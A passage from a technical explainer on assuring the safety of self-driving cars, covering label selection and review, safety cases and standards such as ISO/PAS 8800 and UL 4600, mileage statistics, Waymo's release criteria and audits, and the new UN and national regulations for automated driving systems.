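Models often disagree because an object is too distant or too well hidden for anyone to identify. These hard cases can take up most of the review budget while improving the models little. Jiang and colleagues distinguish them from rare objects, which models get wrong only because the training data contains too few examples. In one test, they used the true labels to select objects that a detector had got wrong, but even this helped little because it favoured the hard cases.

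They therefore removed objects that were more than 50 metres away or had reflected few lidar pulses. They treated a length of more than 7 metres as a sign that a vehicle was rare. Such vehicles made up 24.6 per cent of those selected for labelling with the filter, 13.7 per cent without it and 2.6 per cent with random selection. By combining the filter, the score for unusual objects and automatic labels for the remaining vehicles, they matched a fully trained detector with 16 per cent of the human labels.

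*IDEAL-M3D* (Meier, Günther and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when selecting single objects to label instead of whole images. Its detectors estimated distance from one camera, and these estimates vary most for distant objects. On KITTI, selecting the objects whose estimates varied most gave an average score of 9.07 over the labelling budget, compared with 13.53 for random selection. On Waymo's data the same method did better than random selection, perhaps because neighbouring video frames are so alike that random selection wastes labels. The paper's own method used three different networks to find objects unlike those already labelled. It scored 16.18 on KITTI and, with 60 per cent of the labels, roughly matched a detector trained on all of them.

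Ambiguous frames can also be bad training examples. In *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people sorted images from roadside cameras into clear and ambiguous ones. Detectors trained on the ambiguous images were worse at finding cars and pedestrians, although the number of labels and the mix of classes were the same. The researchers' method first looks for images in which the detector can estimate distance confidently, and it did better on average than the uncertainty-based methods they tested.

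Removing ambiguous frames can also remove objects that the car needs to detect. A car at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop even under full braking, so a filter that excludes objects beyond 50 metres removes some that the car must already have detected to stop in time. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found no benefit from avoiding ambiguous images, because their test set also contained them. A developer can instead limit ambiguous frames to a fixed share of the review budget and prioritise objects in or near the car's path.

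### Labels filled in beforehand

If the same models choose the frames and fill in the labels, automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept the models' answer. This does the most harm when reviewers audit frames on which the models agree. The models are right on 98.8 per cent of those frames, so a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right just as often.

If reviewers accepted half of the wrong labels in the audit, they would report about 18 errors instead of 37, and the developer would estimate 5,000 shared errors instead of 10,000. Reviewers should therefore label audit frames from scratch. The developer should also mix these frames with flagged ones without telling reviewers which are which, because a reviewer who knows that five models agree has less reason to look for errors.

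## Building a safety case and having it checked

Label audits, test scores and reviews of driving each provide evidence on a narrow question. Before a developer puts a car on the road with nobody at the wheel, somebody has to argue that together they show the car is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument. It contains claims, which are statements that somebody could dispute; evidence, such as test reports; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence.

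People writing a safety case most easily leave out the arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set. This supports the claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough only if the test set resembles the roads the car will drive on, its labels are right and failing to detect the other 1 per cent does little harm. Each of these conditions is also a claim that needs its own evidence.

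People who write a safety case may also want it to succeed, and so overlook reasons to doubt it. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo tries to limit this by assigning the writing to safety experts who neither designed nor ran the evaluations. The people who ran the evaluations check that the text describes their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

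### What each standard contributes

Four documents cover most of what goes into a safety case for a self-driving car.

| Document | Main concern | Example for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A broken cable leaves the software without a camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
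| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data and trained models | Labellers overlooked people under umbrellas, and the model learned to do the same |
| UL 4600 | The safety case and its independent assessment | An assessor notices that no evidence covers wheelchair users |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It does not cover "nominal performance", a term used in BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British edition of the standard's ninth part. A detector that works as designed but misses people in glare therefore falls under ISO 21448, as does the design flaw that contributed to the crash in Tempe.

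ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to trained models. Its introduction says that uses of AI vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles for building an argument about a particular system, so a company can't establish that its car is safe by using it as a checklist.

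The American standards body UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, led the drafting. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum score for the car's driving. The developer has to propose a level of performance and defend it.

### One branch, from claim to evidence

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through one branch for a camera system that recognises stop signs. The same steps apply to pedestrians, although pedestrians move and vary more in shape.

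The first step is to decide what "well enough" means. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs it will meet, how many frames show each one and how much distance the car needs to stop. This leads to three requirements. The system must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95 per cent of the frames that have one within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

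The last requirement could mean that at least 99 per cent of such frames must be free of false alarms, or that the system must never report a false sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. Under the first reading, a system checking ten frames a second could report 360 false signs an hour, which other software would have to filter out. An assessor should send a requirement like this back for rewording.

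The 95 per cent requirement has a more serious weakness, because it pools the frames of all signs. A system that detects nineteen signs in every frame and the twentieth in none would meet it, yet the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty. For pedestrians, the requirement should apply to each encounter and limit how long the system may fail to detect anyone. A car at 40 mph on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop, if it starts braking after half a second and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. The developer might therefore require the system to detect everyone near the car's path from 60 metres away, and never to lose anyone for more than 0.3 seconds.

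Next, the developer must choose what to measure. Hawkins combines his three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. But a detector that raises no false alarms can score 0.90 while missing 10 per cent of the signs, twice the 5 per cent allowed. Hawkins acknowledges that the developer must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but describes how to check only the one on position. Separate limits on misses, false alarms and position would be easier to defend.

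#### Labels and data

Hawkins requires every box to contain the whole sign, even when something hides part of it. The labellers receive training on this rule, and reviewers check random samples of their work. He doesn't give the size of the samples or the error rate they have to rule out, so this evidence is too vague to support a numerical claim.

The developer's data also has to represent every viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, concealment and damage to the sign, make 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. An even split would give each class roughly 1,200 images, fewer than one for each combination. Some combinations may never occur, but the developer would still have to show which ones.

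The images come from Germany, but the car is meant for British roads. Hawkins therefore removes signs that Britain doesn't use, but he doesn't mention that signs tend to appear on the other side of the picture in Britain because traffic drives on the left. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the developers added artificial ones and inspected random samples of those produced by a generative model. That check can show that the pictures look right to people, but not that a detector responds to them as it would to real rain.

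#### Test results and known weaknesses

People who took no part in development create the final test set. They include extra images taken at the extremes of the listed conditions, and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The developers then add increasing amounts of artificial haze until the chosen model fails. Its mAP stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

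Hawkins wants this test to show that the system spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but his example includes no measurements of human drivers. The requirement also covers high levels of fog. If a haze level of 0.5 falls short of that, the developer has identified a weakness and can improve the model, add another sensor or restrict the car to thinner fog. Hawkins suggests such a restriction as a possible outcome. It would add to the safety case the claim that the car can tell when the fog is too thick.

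His example stops before the car enters service. ISO/PAS 8800 itself goes further, with a chapter on collecting data from the field, re-evaluating the argument periodically, and retraining and reapproving the model. A complete branch for pedestrians might look like this, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection from 60 metres, with no gap over 0.3 seconds, is strict enough | Stopping distances, and simulations with gaps of different lengths | The road is icier than assumed |
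| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 test labels is wrong | 3,750 random labels without a reported error, and searches of whole images for missing people | Reviewers and labellers follow the same faulty guideline |
| The model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, by day or by night | 3,000 separate encounters in daylight and 3,000 at night, without a failure | Most encounters come from a few streets |
| The car copes with its known weaknesses | Tests in which it recognises thick fog and pulls over | Fog thickens faster than in the tests |
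| The developer will notice if detection gets worse | Random clips reviewed every week, and a named person who can halt the service | Reviewers see only events that raise an alarm |

The label claim assumes that reviewers notice 80 per cent of errors, and both sample sizes come from the rule of three.

Even a complete branch may not support the claim at the top. If each of 3,000 cars has 50 encounters with pedestrians a day, a detector failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 150 failures a day. To support a claim that the car is safe, the developer would also have to show that nearly all of those failures do no harm, perhaps because the pedestrian is walking away or lidar detects the person anyway.

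### The life of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as older standards treat software, with a lifecycle that runs from written requirements to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six steps in this lifecycle.

1. **Requirements.** Engineers work out what the data must contain from the model's safety requirements and the car's operational design domain. If the car will drive at night, the dataset needs pedestrians at night.
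2. **Design.** They decide what to record on real roads, what to simulate, what details to store with each recording and how to divide the data between training and testing.
3. **Implementation.** They collect, clean and label the data.
4. **Verification.** They check the data against the written requirements. In one example, a dataset has 11,000 images, more than the required 10,000, but fails because only 9,500 have complete labels.
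5. **Validation.** They check whether the data suits its purpose. A dataset may pass verification and fail here because nobody thought to write a requirement for wheelchair users.
6. **Maintenance.** They watch for changes on the road, such as a new kind of scooter, and update the data.

Engineers also carry out safety analyses during the first three steps. Besides the two methods described earlier, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers imagine one thing going wrong, such as a labeller skipping a frame, and trace the consequences. They suggest a fourth method, system-theoretic process analysis, for hazards caused by interactions between several parts.

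ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties that a dataset should have, including accuracy, completeness, traceability and independence between training and test data. Independence is among the easiest to lose. If neighbouring video frames are split between the training and test sets, or cars record the same streets for both, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings often cover the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, mapping models scored significantly lower.

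The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full international standard needs. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and in March abandoned a proposal for a second part in the same format. On 7 October 2026, it registered two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The first will define terms and concepts, and the second will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning, and examples of their use. Registration only starts the project, so developers will have to rely on the 2024 document for some time. Work on a separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

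### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. Levels tend to be higher for a car without a driver because nobody on board can step in.

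Developing everything to level D is expensive, so the standard allows decomposition. Engineers assign a safety requirement to two redundant channels, either of which could fulfil it alone, and develop each channel to a lower level. For example, they may split a level D requirement into two at level B.

The split is valid only if the channels are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that otherwise each channel keeps the original level. Engineers therefore have to look for two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one channel's failure causes the other to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both.

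Training data is a common cause of failure for two networks that share it, because gaps in the labels can lead both to make the same errors. Running the networks on separate computers doesn't remove that cause. They may also share a pretrained model or the software that prepares the images. A developer who counted them as two independent safeguards would be claiming protection against errors that both can make.

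Engineers have sometimes misread the decomposition rule. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped to develop ISO 26262, stresses that the rule concerns systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or specification. It isn't meant to lower the ASIL for random hardware failures.

Several proposals try to make learned channels different enough to fail independently. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests varying the type of model and the training data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for at least three components that either use different kinds of input or have different models, data and development teams. It warns that even then each component may need the precautions of the original safety level. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also suggests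 using different organisations and technologies, but it reports that diverse channels failed together in experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others, so such differences are useful but don't establish independence.

Training networks to make unrelated errors can make the individual networks worse. Gottschalk and colleagues found this in preliminary experiments with a special loss function that could bring the average correlation between the networks' errors down to zero.

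In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) describe a more cautious design for driverless freight trains, in which two channels detect obstacles on the track. If both channels report an obstacle, the train acts on the shorter of the two reported distances. If they disagree for long, the system reports an error. They recommend building one channel from conventional image processing, without AI. Their second choice is to use two differently trained networks. In either case, they require a statistical test of whether the channels are independent.

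Such a test can't rule out weak dependence. In the earlier example, a camera channel and a lidar channel that failed independently would both miss about six pedestrians in 10,000. Even if the test found exactly six shared misses, the true rate could be almost twice as high, because the 95 per cent upper bound for a count of six is 11.8. The safety case should therefore use the upper bound from the test as the rate of shared misses, rather than multiply the channels' separate rates.

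### What miles prove

Driving on public roads tests everything at once, including whatever the safety case forgot. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving this would take. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again:

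3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale. A large commercial fleet driving four million miles a week, a rate Waymo's cars exceeded in February 2026, would cover the same distance in about 16 months. But those cars would already be carrying paying passengers, so the evidence would come too late to support the decision to put them into service.

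The test is also hard to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one death in that distance. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. If a sixth of road deaths are pedestrians, showing the same for pedestrian deaths alone would take about 1.65 billion miles without one.

Less severe crashes are more common, so differences in their rates can be detected sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. In a 2024 study written with Waymo employees, the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims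 and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

The differences are large, and they appear both in insurance claims, which depend on who was liable, and in crash counts, which include crashes that somebody else caused. Still, Waymo employees helped write both studies, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The human benchmarks also need adjusting, because people leave many minor crashes unreported and don't drive on the same mix of streets as Waymo's cars. These problems could shift the results, but they would have to be very large to reverse them.

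The comparisons provide much less evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably, and about dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. For example, a mile in which a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child still counts as safe.

#### When the software changes

A fleet's software may change as it accumulates miles. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, but only 20 million of them with the current release, those 20 million miles alone can rule out only a death rate above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The other 180 million count only if the new release drives at least as safely as the old ones, which is what the developer wants to show.

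Some evidence from earlier releases is still useful, since a change to how the car parks probably doesn't affect how it crosses junctions. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo uses data from earlier releases where it remains "behaviorally relevant", and relies on it more or less depending on what has changed. That is sensible, but the company decides what is relevant, and it could misjudge this because fixing one error can bring back another.

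A long record can support a different claim, about how the company approves releases. If Waymo predicts the crash rate of every release and the actual rate keeps matching the prediction, people have more reason to trust the next release. But each release then counts as only one trial, however many miles the cars drive with it. Twenty good releases in a row would still be compatible with a process that lets through a bad one 14 per cent of the time.

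### Waymo's twelve criteria

Because crash statistics arrive late, a developer has to judge each release beforehand. Favarò and colleagues list the twelve criteria Waymo uses to do this. The aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the industry's standards usually define safety.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and put the necessary safeguards in place |
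| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
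| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the car obeys the most important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
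| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", which staff track until they resolve them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending them |

These criteria cover both the car's performance and the company's work. A claim about detecting pedestrians would draw on several of them, because the same weakness could appear as a failed requirement, a simulated collision or a bug.

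Each method has an owner who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also approve it with limits, such as barring its use in dense fog, introducing it to a few cars at first, or capping the miles the fleet may drive in each city. Such caps reduce how many people an undiscovered fault could affect, but they don't protect the first person exposed to it.

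Waymo compares predicted crashes with a human benchmark, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so readers can't tell how much better than the benchmark a release must be. The board weighs all twelve criteria by judgment, and none automatically decides the result, so a good crash forecast might outweigh a poor record on one traffic rule. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can block a release and has done so, but outsiders can't tell which kinds of events can. Waymo employees propose the targets, approve them and judge whether the release meets them.

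Waymo answers some of this. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, and that industry and regulators should agree on how to measure them before setting minimum values. They also say the twelve criteria are not sufficient on their own, and cite other papers that explain how Waymo sets some of its targets. Waymo describes *Safe to Deploy* as the most detailed account any developer has given of these decisions, and hopes it will guide others.

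The objection to adding up risks is sound, because a forced total would hide the judgments behind it. But Waymo already sets a target for each criterion before it evaluates a release, so it could publish those targets and the results without combining them. Until it does, outsiders can use the paper to check whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but they have to trust Waymo about the results.

### The TÜV SÜD audits

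An outside auditor can check some information that the public can't see. In 2025, the German certification company TÜV SÜD completed audits of two Waymo programmes, one for managing the safety case and one for remote assistance.

According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its safety case programme by reading the company's policies on how staff write claims, choose evidence and keep the case up to date, and by interviewing employees to see whether they followed those policies. They confirmed that the programme met guidance on assessing safety cases from the AVSC, an industry consortium, and the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such arguments. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices, spent several days on site and compared their findings with another AVSC guide.

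Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the audits verify that the company's methods are "robust, credible, and built in accordance with the highest standards". The audits do make it harder to dismiss the safety case as a public relations exercise, because the auditors saw internal documents and spoke to staff. A company without proper records would have struggled to satisfy them.

But both audits only checked whether procedures followed guidance. An auditor can confirm that every claim has evidence without establishing that the evidence is correct. A company can follow a faulty labelling guideline perfectly and record every check. An assistant who has completed approved training may still wrongly report that a school bus's signals are off, as one did in Austin.

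In its account, Waymo mentions no weaknesses that the auditors found and doesn't say how many claims they traced back to the original data. An audit of performance would need to trace claims this way. The auditor could pick the claims at random, have independent people relabel a sample of the test images, and rerun the tests on recordings the developer had never seen.

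## What regulators require of driverless vehicles

Waymo chose to let TÜV SÜD audit its safety case programme. New United Nations rules for ADSs allow countries to make such an audit a condition of approval. Governments adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles. There are two sets, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185). Both cover cars, buses, vans and lorries and have the same technical requirements, but they belong to different treaties and so have different legal effects.

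### A competent and careful driver

The draft UNECE regulation of January 2026 requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. About 30 per cent of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Without those deaths, the rate would fall from 1.09 to roughly 0.76 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 393 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matches human drivers.

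Manufacturers must work out for themselves what a competent and careful driver would do. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of UN vehicle document summaries, describes draft guidance that manufacturers should explain their method, but the guidance doesn't favour any method. They may, for example, compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a model of a driver or a list of good driving behaviours.

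Whether a crash counts as unavoidable can depend on how quickly the model driver reacts. An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, includes guidance in which a careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If a manufacturer's model driver took 2 seconds, the car would travel another 14 metres before braking, and the manufacturer could classify as unavoidable some crashes that the first driver would have avoided.

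### What the manufacturer has to show

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties in GTR 26. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after they enter service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors must check the safety management system, which has to cover the whole life of the ADS.

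Under the draft guidance, an authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work and who is responsible for what. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to delete a sentence saying that companies should actively develop staff competence through structured training. The new wording refers to "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. As with the TÜV SÜD audits, confirming that a plan exists doesn't show whether the people who approve software releases understand the evidence they are given.

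Simulations have to meet credibility criteria, because a manufacturer's vehicle could otherwise pass tests in a simulation that is easier than real driving. If a simulated car stops from 40 mph in 25 metres but the real car needs 30, the simulation would show the car stopping safely for a pedestrian 27 metres ahead whom the real car would hit. Measuring the real car's stopping distance on a test track would reveal the error. It is harder to check whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

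The authority also runs or witnesses confirmatory tests. According to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors can choose test scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and these scenarios may be inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. If the ADS contributes to a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must show that it has found and dealt with the cause before approval.

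The guidance is less demanding about sample sizes. For tests with human participants, it encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations and to include people other than engineers. For tests of how the car responds when something goes wrong, the European Commission proposed removing the earlier references to statistical methods. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice and number of scenarios, but would not have to state what failure rate the tests rule out.

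### Monitoring, and software that changes

The manufacturer must monitor vehicles in service and report the results. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system so that investigators can find out, for instance, whether the ADS was active when a crash happened.

Crashes are rare, so regulators are also interested in measures that give earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two such measures, using American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A score of 0.883 means that the measure will rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. But neither measure would flag a car that breaks a traffic rule when nobody is nearby.

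A car that kept learning from its own driving would soon be running software that nobody had tested. A UN working paper on artificial intelligence, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, rules this out for regulated safety systems. If a developer retrains a model, the new version needs fresh validation and assessment, and the developer must release it under the UN regulation on software updates. The World Forum adopted similar advice in 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). An update should not "significantly modify" a certified function unless the manufacturer resumes certification.

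These papers are guidance, not part of R185, and "significantly" leaves a lot to judgment. A retrained detector may have the same function (finding pedestrians) and a higher average score, yet miss more wheelchair users. Whether that counts as a significant change depends on whether anyone tested the detector separately on wheelchair users.

### Training data and remote assistance

Regulators largely leave training data to the manufacturer's own processes and safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which asks the American public to comment on the draft regulation, describes six groups of provisions, none of them devoted to training data. A manufacturer that relies on test scores in its safety case should have to defend the labels behind them, but whether it does depends on how closely the assessor reads the case.

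In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to fill what it considers a gap in the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the system would cover data, model development, testing and changes to the model. Authorities would supervise the company's process instead of reapproving model updates. That would be quicker, but it would remove an outside check on retrained models, which may have picked up new errors.

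Japan has also pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell why an end-to-end system caused a crash, or to reproduce what it did. It proposed that experts first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules.

Remote assistance was on a list of topics that the original texts had not addressed when the UN's expert group planned its future work in spring 2026. The United Kingdom has since proposed sorting remote support into four kinds:

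- termination, which disables the ADS until someone lifts the order
- fleet management, in which staff observe vehicles without driving them
- assistance, which gives the ADS information while it keeps driving
- remote driving, in which a person elsewhere drives

The British paper suggests agreeing on definitions before adding any requirements. One possible requirement would cover how an automated driving system must behave when expected support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco during the power cut.

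The rules do cover people inside the car who may have to take over. The current text treats where the person is looking as one sign of being ready. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group also want evidence that the person is in a position to operate the controls and has responded properly to the handover. They want the ADS to give up control gradually, and to take it back if the car becomes unsafe. These additions seem sensible given how long people took to resume control in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator.

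### Two treaties with different effects

R185 falls under a 1958 treaty. When one country's authority approves a type of vehicle under R185, other countries that apply the regulation generally have to accept the approval. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members include countries that don't use this approval system, such as the United States and China. GTR 26 doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each member is expected to start its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and according to NHTSA, a country that decides it can't do so must give written notice of the reason.

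GTR 26 has been in the treaty's register since the vote on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those in favour, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

R185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. They have six months to do so from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice that still described R185 as a draft. UN News had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

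Authorities may have to apply R185 before they have agreed how to interpret it. An interpretation document, which explains the requirements without adding new ones, went to the World Forum's November 2026 session as an informal paper. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. Some countries had wanted it sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their own consultations.

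### Approval before sale

| | Before a driverless car enters service | Afterwards | Relevant UN instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the type of vehicle | Reporting to authorities, which can withdraw approval | R185 |
| United Kingdom | Authorities approve the vehicle and authorise its use without a driver | Monitoring, with powers to suspend authorisation | R185 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself; some states also require a permit | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | GTR 26, if NHTSA adopts it |
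| China | The government approves vehicle models | Government supervision and recalls | GTR 26, through national rules |

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. To approve a type of vehicle, an authority examines the manufacturer's documents and safety management system and carries out tests.

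Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation to drive itself, in addition to vehicle approval. A named company remains answerable for how it drives. The Act also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26 but has "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In June, China voted for GTR 26 and then said it was willing to implement it, while international industry groups described the Chinese rules as still developing.

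### Self-certification in the United States

US regulators do not approve car models before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can test it afterwards. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. Some are also written for cars with a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, particularly those with an ADS.

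NHTSA's main power is to require recalls after vehicles are sold. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer has to recall it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. For an ADS, the repair may be a software update that takes a few minutes to install. To find defects, NHTSA relies on complaints, its own investigations and a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to collect these reports for another three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on "safety critical information".

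This system depends on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

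Each state sets its own permit rules. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, and a company needs another regulator's approval before it can charge passengers. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. In Pennsylvania, Waymo still had to keep a safety driver in its cars in September 2026.

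Congress has discussed a national law for years. The House passed a bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. In early 2026, House members put forward another, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers to prepare a safety case. In March, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still found no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems.

NHTSA is also moving slowly. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency already considered process requirements based on standards such as UL 4600, alongside engineering requirements for the car. In July 2026, it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters that include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027 and may be extended.

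### Does the EU AI Act apply to cars?

The EU's AI Act covers data quality and human oversight, which the UN rules treat lightly. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, and it mentions automation bias.

Neither article applies directly to an ADS that falls under the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act lists those laws in Section B of its first annex and exempts the products they cover from most of its duties. Articles 107 and 109 change the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI "into account" when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has to follow the data and oversight requirements only to the extent that the Commission puts them into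 vehicle rules.

Under this arrangement, manufacturers don't have to satisfy two approval systems at once. The Commission can also adapt the articles to driving, where "human oversight" can't mean that someone approves every steering movement. But an obligation to take the articles "into account" is weak, and it doesn't specify how many wrong labels an authority should accept.

### Safety cases against fixed tests

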